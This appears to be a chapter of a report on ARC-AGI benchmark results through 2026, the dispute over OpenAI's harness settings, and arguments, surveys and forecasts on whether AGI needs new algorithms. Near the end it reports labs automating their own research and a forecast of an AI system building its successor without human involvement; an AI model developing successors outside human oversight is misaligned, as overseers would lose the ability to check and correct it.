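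*Less is More* (Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) shows that a small network can solve some of the puzzles. Its Tiny Recursive Model has two layers and 7 million weights, over a thousand times fewer than the models above, and was not trained on text. It stores a draft answer and a separate working state. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the working state several times and then uses the result to revise the draft. Reusing the same two layers lets it take more consecutive steps than a single pass allows, without adding weights. During training, gradient descent lowers the draft's error after every round, so the network learns to improve wrong answers. The model scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards.

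The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers, along with around a thousand altered versions of each puzzle. The model also learned a separate code for every puzzle. It can't solve an unfamiliar puzzle without more training, so its training amounts to test-time training on all the puzzles at once. The result is still good evidence that gradient descent can find new rules from a handful of examples if a designer supplies the right transformations.

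CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and co-authors, trains a new network from random weights on each puzzle, with no other data. It searches for the shortest description of all the grids in the puzzle, including the missing one. Like Solomonoff induction, it favors short explanations, but only among those the network's design allows.

| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | 4% |
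| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| NVARC | 4 billion | not given | 24% |

NVARC won the 2025 competition. Two NVIDIA employees built it by fine-tuning a small language model on artificial puzzles and adding test-time training. Its score is from the hidden competition puzzles, while the other two systems' scores are from public ones. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams competed, and the winning entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

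### Scores and human baselines

Large commercial models had overtaken these systems by mid-2026. The figures for the first competition come from ARC Prize (2024). Those from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except for Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize published separately.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Before the 2024 competition | Best system | 33% |
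| ARC-AGI-1 | End of the 2024 competition | Best entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | NVARC | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
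| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard software | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The 0.50% is the figure after ARC Prize revised its scoring in April. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The human score of 100% often quoted for these tests is the score of a whole panel. At least two untrained people solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, but the average tester solved only about 60% of the puzzles they tried. The best models therefore passed the average person on ARC-AGI-2 well before they matched the panel. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who between them could solve every game. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

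### The dispute over the harness

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by choosing actions and seeing how the grid changes. The score compares the number of actions used on each level with a human baseline, so a player who finishes a level with more actions than the baseline gets only part of the credit. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean that the model finished 30% of the levels.

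The harness is the software that connects the model to the game, and it also determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and its own short notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move.

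OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

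ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, where "effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Effort | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

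With OpenAI's context management, Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness. A model that does no private reasoning should have little of it to preserve, so most of that 61-point gain probably comes from a better record of the game so far. On the standard harness, Astra scored only half as much at low effort as it did with no extra reasoning, possibly because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

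Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the software behind the higher score as closed to rival developers, but TNW notes that it uses documented features available to any OpenAI customer. TNW also notes that, with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. The gain from better context management is therefore not limited to OpenAI's models.

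Human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so deleting a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that people did not have. ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should manage with only the notes it chooses to keep. The standard score is better for comparing models. The higher score is more relevant to whether a system built around a trained network can learn an unfamiliar game, because keeping a record of play gives the model no hints about the game's rules.

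In its results for October and November 2026, ARC Prize lists scores above 97% for models from Google and Anthropic and 100% for GPT-6.2, but does not name the harness. The same table gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95%, which matches the result with OpenAI's settings, so the later scores should not be compared with the 62.7%.

### Learning the rule during the test

The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence that models have become better at learning new rules in context, from what they observe during the test while their weights stay fixed. With OpenAI's settings and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Blind trial and error would take far more actions. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected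 machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

Astra's notes help explain this. It described the games in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves that lengthen and shorten coloured bars. In a separate test that also let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For one maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. This is induction as Li and co-authors define it, except that the system also has to collect its own examples.

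Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes these notes as symbolic models of the kind he had long argued for, but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. The games can't show how robust it is, because their rules are deterministic and every game has a fixed goal.

The results contradict the strong prediction in *Deep Learning with Python*, at least for a complete system. A language model that can keep notes can make some progress in a hidden game whose rules it has to discover. The prediction could still be true of a network that answers in a single pass, but the commercial models are not tested that way.

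### Searching longer during the test

Scores on the earlier versions rose partly because systems spent more computation on each puzzle. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq put GPT-5.2 inside a system that controlled its prompts and reasoning strategy. The system scored 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 15 percentage points above the previous best, for less than $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

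ARC Prize (2025) calls these methods refinement loops and treats them as the year's main advance. Like coding agents, they use the errors in one attempt to improve the next. The attempt can be a program or, as in the Tiny Recursive Model, the state of a network. ARC Prize even says that "refinement is intelligence", though it adds that general intelligence still needs new ideas.

Search without a trained network still solves far fewer puzzles. In 2026, Case and Danger built a system that evolves short programs from hand-written grid operations, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. When they combined it with NVARC, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which they report is better than either alone. The network and the search evidently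 solve partly different puzzles, as the program writer and grid predictor did in 2024.

With OpenAI's context management, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the games at every level of effort. Long deliberation before each move added almost nothing, so more search is a poor explanation for its result.

### Practising on similar puzzles

The hidden sets prevent a model from memorising particular answers, but they can't stop developers from training on thousands of puzzles in the same style, which Li and co-authors showed a language model can easily generate. *ARC Prize 2025* takes this possibility seriously, arguing that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how well their training covers the relevant knowledge, and that this has created new forms of contamination. In one case, a Gemini 3 model's reasoning used ARC's mapping of digits to colours, although the prompt had not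 mentioned ARC or its colours.

Such practice undermines the test in the way Chollet wanted to avoid, because the system gains its skill from extensive training data. A network trained on a vast range of grid puzzles can recognise a new one as a variation or combination of familiar rules. This amortised inference is a real ability, but the score no longer measures how efficiently the system learns from scratch.

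The scores of smaller models suggest that skill on static grids doesn't transfer well to games. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. The long games in ARC-AGI-3 also demand more memory, so the gap isn't due only to more practice on grids. But if these models had a general ability to infer new rules, they should have scored more than a few per cent.

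Scores have also risen faster on each new version. ARC-AGI-2 took about 14 months to go from 3.0% to 92.5%, while ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.50% to 62.7% in less than six. Either general improvement or developers learning to prepare for ARC Prize's tests could explain this, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much each contributed. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are somewhat harder to prepare for than the earlier grids, because they were new in 2026 and a model has to discover the goal as well as the rule. ARC Prize says that the hidden games can't be memorised. This is true of the individual games, but a model can still learn their general style.

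ARC Prize says that Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI". In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, says the model effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The two statements are consistent because parity in deterministic games with fixed goals is a much weaker claim than general intelligence.

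The competitions give clearer evidence than the commercial scores about why a system performs well, because winners must publish their methods and all entrants work within the same computing limits. ARC Prize scheduled the results of the 2026 competition for 4 December. Scores on the hidden games should show how much of Astra's performance a small system with a known training set can reproduce.

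## Whether general intelligence needs new algorithms: arguments, surveys and forecasts

Astra's results bear on an older dispute about whether networks trained by gradient descent can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The case for new algorithms rests on three premises:

1. General intelligence requires inferring structured hypotheses, such as rules and programs, from limited evidence.
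2. SGD cannot teach a network to do this.
3. Adding search, tools or written reasoning to a trained network does not make up for the lack.

If all three are true, general intelligence needs new algorithms. But people can reasonably deny each of them.

A system that has already practised almost every task might not need to infer new rules. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* raises this possibility for language models, whose knowledge is far broader than any person's. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unfinished draft by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2020, counters with a thought experiment about a program that continues any text by looking up what followed the same words in an internet of 10^(10^10) words. The program might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earn a trillion dollars a year, but it could not go beyond its data. Broad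 knowledge could therefore be enough for most paid work but not for AGI as ARC Prize defines it.

The second premise is false as a general claim. Small networks trained by gradient descent have learned procedures that work on new inputs, and larger ones have learned to approximate Bayesian inference. The impossibility theorems cover special cases such as large random parities. A weaker premise, that gradient descent fails on the particular hypotheses general intelligence needs, could still be true, but nobody has shown that scientific theories or the rules of everyday life resemble parities.

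Coding agents and Astra's play are evidence against the third premise. Its defenders can reply that the missing intelligence comes from the people who design the software around the model, called a harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This reply doesn't explain Astra's best score, because the harness used for it contained no strategy for any game.

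### The claim in 2017 and its authors' later views

In February 2017, the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that AGI would need a conceptual breakthrough. People can reason with general statements such as "all men are mortal". To give that statement a probability, a system must settle what counts as a man. If its data are 64 × 64 pixel images, it must separate the possible images that show men from those that don't, and the division must still work for 128 × 128 images. Constantin called a category that still works after such changes a concept, and a mere cluster of similar data points a percept. She believed that nobody knew how to build concepts into a machine. She also regarded neural networks as simplified Bayesian models, so she expected them to fail at any problem that nobody could solve with Bayesian models.

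The weak step in this argument is the inference that training cannot find what researchers cannot design. Constantin acknowledged that a network might learn the concept of objects without being designed to, but thought this as unlikely as finding a cure for cancer by accident in a mass of biological data. Yet the small transformer trained on modular addition learned a trigonometric method that researchers understood only afterwards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown, more than designed", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

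By about mid-2024, Constantin had come to expect that the industry would eventually create minds as intelligent as ours, as she wrote in *Rethinking AI*. Her main reason was that investors had put hundreds of millions of dollars into robotics and other alternatives, after she had assumed that nobody would fund researchers with unusual ideas. She had changed her mind about whether someone would find the missing ideas, which is compatible with thinking that scale alone won't supply them. She still doubted that the models of the time had real agency, or that a system could master the physical world without experiments.

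Chollet's essay *The limitations of deep learning* (May 2017), on the blog of his software library Keras, made a prediction that was easier to test. Chollet claimed that no deep learning model could learn to turn a new product description into a codebase, even if it was trained on millions of descriptions and the source code that engineers wrote for them. He argued that a network is a chain of continuous transformations that works only close to its training data. He also argued that for most programs, either no network of practical size could represent them or training could not find the right weights.

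This prediction failed. Chollet had said that programming in general was beyond a neural network, however much data it had, but by 2021 Codex could write some short functions correctly from a description in one attempt, without any search. He could still say that a network alone does not produce a codebase, because systems that build large programs also run tests and repair their mistakes.

His claim about scale has better support. According to Deep Learning with Python, developers scaled up base language models by about 50,000 times between 2019 and 2025, yet their scores on the original ARC puzzles rose only from 0% to around 10%. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o3, which used far more computation on each puzzle. The book describes o3 as showing signs of genuine fluid intelligence, but notes as a drawback that its best result cost over $20,000 per puzzle.

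Chollet's public position has also softened. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to language models, as Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. By March 2026, on Y Combinator's podcast, he was predicting AGI by about 2030. Summify's summary of the episode, *François Chollet*, reports that he considered scaling productive but far from optimal, and gave his own alternative a 10–15% chance of success. These figures suggest that he thinks AGI is more likely to come from somebody else's method. If so, the disagreement is now mostly about efficiency, and his claim is much smaller than the one he made in 2017.

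Soon afterwards, he said that any rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). The scores rose rapidly within six months.

### What counts as a new algorithm

People on both sides often expect the same changes to help and disagree only about whether to call them new algorithms. At least five things could change:

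| What changes | Example | Use in leading systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule that adjusts the model | A symbolic replacement for gradient descent | None known |
| The objective | Rewards for verified answers | Standard |
| The network's design | The transformer, introduced in June 2017 | Standard |
| The software around the network | Generating, testing and repairing programs | Standard for code |
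| When learning happens | Weights that keep changing during use | Mostly experimental |

If only the first row counts, leading systems have not needed a new algorithm. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* points out that the basic combination of deep networks and SGD has hardly changed since 1986. If every row counts, the field has adopted several new algorithms since 2017, and the claim that it needed them is true but no longer controversial.

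Constantin drew the line somewhere between these extremes, counting neural networks and backpropagation (the standard way of calculating gradients layer by layer) as breakthroughs and designs such as the convolutional network as minor advances. By that standard, the transformer, which appeared four months later, is a minor advance. She therefore seems to have been right that AGI would need at least minor advances, but we don't yet know whether it will also need a breakthrough, as she forecast.

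The most useful definition of a "new algorithm" here is a method of learning or inference that engineers cannot get by adding data, computing power or ordinary software to today's methods. A faster optimiser would not qualify, because it would train the same networks to do much the same things. A search procedure around a trained network doesn't qualify either, because engineers already know how to build one. The boundary between new and existing methods moves over time. For example, chain of thought began as a prompting trick, and developers later made it part of training.

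### The case for new methods

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One relies on similarity, as when someone sorts beetles into types by their appearance. The other relies on an exact match, as when a programmer notices that two functions have the same structure and replaces them with one. He thinks deep learning is good at the first and almost incapable of the second.

His remedy is a guided search for programs. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a network that extracts reusable pieces of program from large datasets and stores them in a library. For a new problem, the network identifies promising pieces and a symbolic search assembles them. Useful new pieces go into the library, which shortens later searches. This extends DeepCoder's division of work between network and search. When Chollet and Mike Knoop founded their laboratory, Ndea, they planned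 to merge program synthesis with deep learning, according to McKay's *François Chollet Launches Ndea, a New AI Lab Focused on AGI*. The 2026 podcast describes a more radical aim of replacing the network itself with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. Ndea calls the method for finding such models "symbolic descent".

Sheneman's experiments support part of this view, since explicit search chose a program's structure far better than gradient descent did. But search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. Chollet concedes in his book that program synthesis can so far produce only very short programs, while language models already write long ones.

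Gary Marcus argues that ordinary neural networks lack the ability to work with variables. His late-2018 essay in Nautilus gives the example of the equation x = y + 2. A person who understands it can substitute any value for y and compute x, but an ordinary network needs many examples to approximate the rule. Marcus therefore wants hybrids that use deep learning for perception and symbols for abstract reasoning. His 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, had already distinguished networks that implement symbolic machinery from those that try to do without it, and criticised only the latter.

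This distinction makes his position hard to refute with a successful network. Exoo and colleagues trained a transformer that learned to attach values to variables, so Marcus could count it as symbolic. He regards Astra's symbolic notes as vindication, and they do support his view that reasoning benefits from symbols. But Astra wrote the notes itself, which weakens the case for engineers building the symbols in by hand.

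Brenden Lake, Joshua Tenenbaum and their co-authors argued in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) that machines need causal models made of parts they can recombine. They pointed to a network that played each Atari game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with had practised for about two. Probabilistic programs can represent causes explicitly and learn from few examples, as Lake's character-drawing programs did, but someone usually has to supply the language they are written in. Lake has also found that ordinary networks can do more with the right training. In 2023, he and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of small invented languages, and it then combined new words about as systematically as people do.

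Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of convolutional networks, wants machines to learn a model of the world largely from video. In his design, one network turns an observation into an abstract description and another predicts the description of what comes next. The system can then ignore unpredictable details, such as how every leaf on a tree moves, and plan by trying out actions in the model. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But his world models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, so he is proposing a new objective and new data rather than a new optimiser. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* doubts that the data are the problem, because Helen Keller became highly intelligent despite losing her sight and hearing at 19 months, and because it is unclear why rich visual input should matter for a task like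 writing code.

In interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025, Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy all criticised how present systems learn. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected that language models learn to predict what people would say rather than what will happen, and that they stop learning once they are in use. He wants agents that learn continually from the results of their own actions. Karpathy put AGI about a decade away, partly because models cannot retain what they learn on the job. He also criticised rewards for final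 answers because they reinforce every step of a successful solution, including mistaken ones.

*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* generalises the point about data by equating intelligence with the rate at which a system improves for each additional piece of data. It argues that good starting weights give a learner a head start and a better architecture multiplies its performance by a constant, but only the learning rule changes the rate. The draft ranks methods by how well they generalise, with lookup tables at level 1, shallow methods at level 2, deep learning at level 3 and people at level 4. It estimates that deep learning uses about 10¹¹ operations per token and the brain about 10¹⁵. It also claims that a method at one level cannot learn to imitate one at a higher level, so training a deep network on more tasks will never produce a human-level learner.

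A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while the internet holds about 10¹³ tokens by the draft's estimate, some 100,000 times as many. This gap in data is real, but the claim about levels is too strong. TabPFN was trained by gradient descent, yet it learns from small tables better than older methods do. In this domain, a slow learning method has produced a much faster one, although TabPFN's limits are consistent with the draft's narrower point that such learning depends on the range of the original training.

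### The case for present methods

Some researchers at the leading laboratories think present methods are close to sufficient. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". On Patel's podcast that May, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued that even if algorithms stopped improving, developers could collect enough data on each kind of office work to automate most of it within about five years. On their view, models learn inefficiently, but this doesn't matter much for the economy. *Large language models are general but not that general* similarly grants that people generalise far more widely than models from much less data, but expects piecemeal improvement to continue even without breakthroughs.

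The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in spring 2026 would double seven times by late 2028, reaching about 2,000 hours, or a working year. This assumes that the trend continues well beyond the task lengths METR can measure reliably.

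Trends can mislead. In the unsigned draft, the author recalls expecting in 2020 that something like GPT-7 would be AGI, because each GPT model had improved so predictably, and later deciding that even GPT-1000 would lack important abilities. Arguments from current failures have also held up poorly. The draft cited GPT-4's inability to win at tic-tac-toe as evidence of a limit that neither scale nor reinforcement learning could remove. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* treated failure on ARC puzzles as a sign that examples in a prompt may only help a model recall what it has already learned, but models now solve almost all of those puzzles. Extrapolation did better on ARC-AGI-3. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted saturation by the end of the year, which turned out to be slightly too slow if Astra's score with OpenAI's settings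 counts.

### Whether present systems could find the missing algorithm

If general intelligence needs a new algorithm, AI systems might discover it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, AI systems first automate programming, then speed up research until it yields new forms of memory and learning.

Some claims by advocates of new methods make this more plausible. Chollet suggested on the podcast that the core of an AGI might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. According to the unsigned draft, evolution found the human learning algorithm by searching over short programs (genomes), and the only known way to search similarly over Python programs was to have people write them. Language models now write such programs, and AlphaEvolve searches over them.

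Testing the candidates is the harder part, because a new learning algorithm may look worse than a well-tuned transformer until someone trains it at great expense. Small tests could therefore lead researchers to reject the right idea, just as Sheneman's search favoured the wrong influenza model after incomplete fits.

The laboratories report rapid automation of their own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.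 According to Alberto, OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol "autonomously post-trained" a smaller model.

If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. The gain would be smaller if people had to check the results or wait for computing time. There is also little evidence that the systems can judge new ideas well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

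Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops between AI and AI research are not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose instead that a 10% improvement in a system speeds up research enough to produce a further 5%, which then produces 2.5%. The improvements would add up to about 20% and then stop, unless people contributed more work or computing power. The laboratories' figures are consistent with this finding, because automation can grow quickly even when each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

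Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The successor might not use a new algorithm, since it could be a larger model trained in the same way.

### What surveys and forecasts can establish

Surveys differ in their respondents and their definitions of AGI. The AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, asked about methods, while the research group AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about dates. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

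| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 AI researchers and other experts | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | 2,778 authors of papers at leading AI conferences | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers? | 50% chance by 2047 |
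| AI Impacts, late 2023 | The same | When will every occupation be fully automatable? | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel and superforecasters | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | If before 2100, median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

Only the AAAI result directly addresses whether new algorithms are needed, and its wording doesn't settle the question. Two researchers who both expected AGI from language models combined with reinforcement learning and search could answer differently, one choosing "unlikely" because those additions go beyond scaling and the other choosing "likely" because they count as current approaches. The respondents also answered before most of the gains from reasoning models.

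The other surveys show how much the wording matters. AI Impacts' two questions describe nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks, yet the median dates are 69 years apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100, so their overall probability for 2050 is only about 40%.

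Expert opinion can show that there is no consensus that scale is sufficient, but it is poor evidence about dates. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Many of the best-known experts also have a commercial interest in one answer. The laboratories sell language models, while Chollet, LeCun and Sutskever have founded companies to pursue alternatives.

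Claims that AGI has already arrived depend even more on the definition. When OpenAI released Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, as he had in March. Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of an "AGI era" that might begin with this model, the previous one or the next. Marcus replied that Huang had not defined AGI, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

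A bet with agreed conditions is more informative. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. One task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, which is close to what Chollet called impossible in 2017. When Astra appeared, Marcus said that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten.
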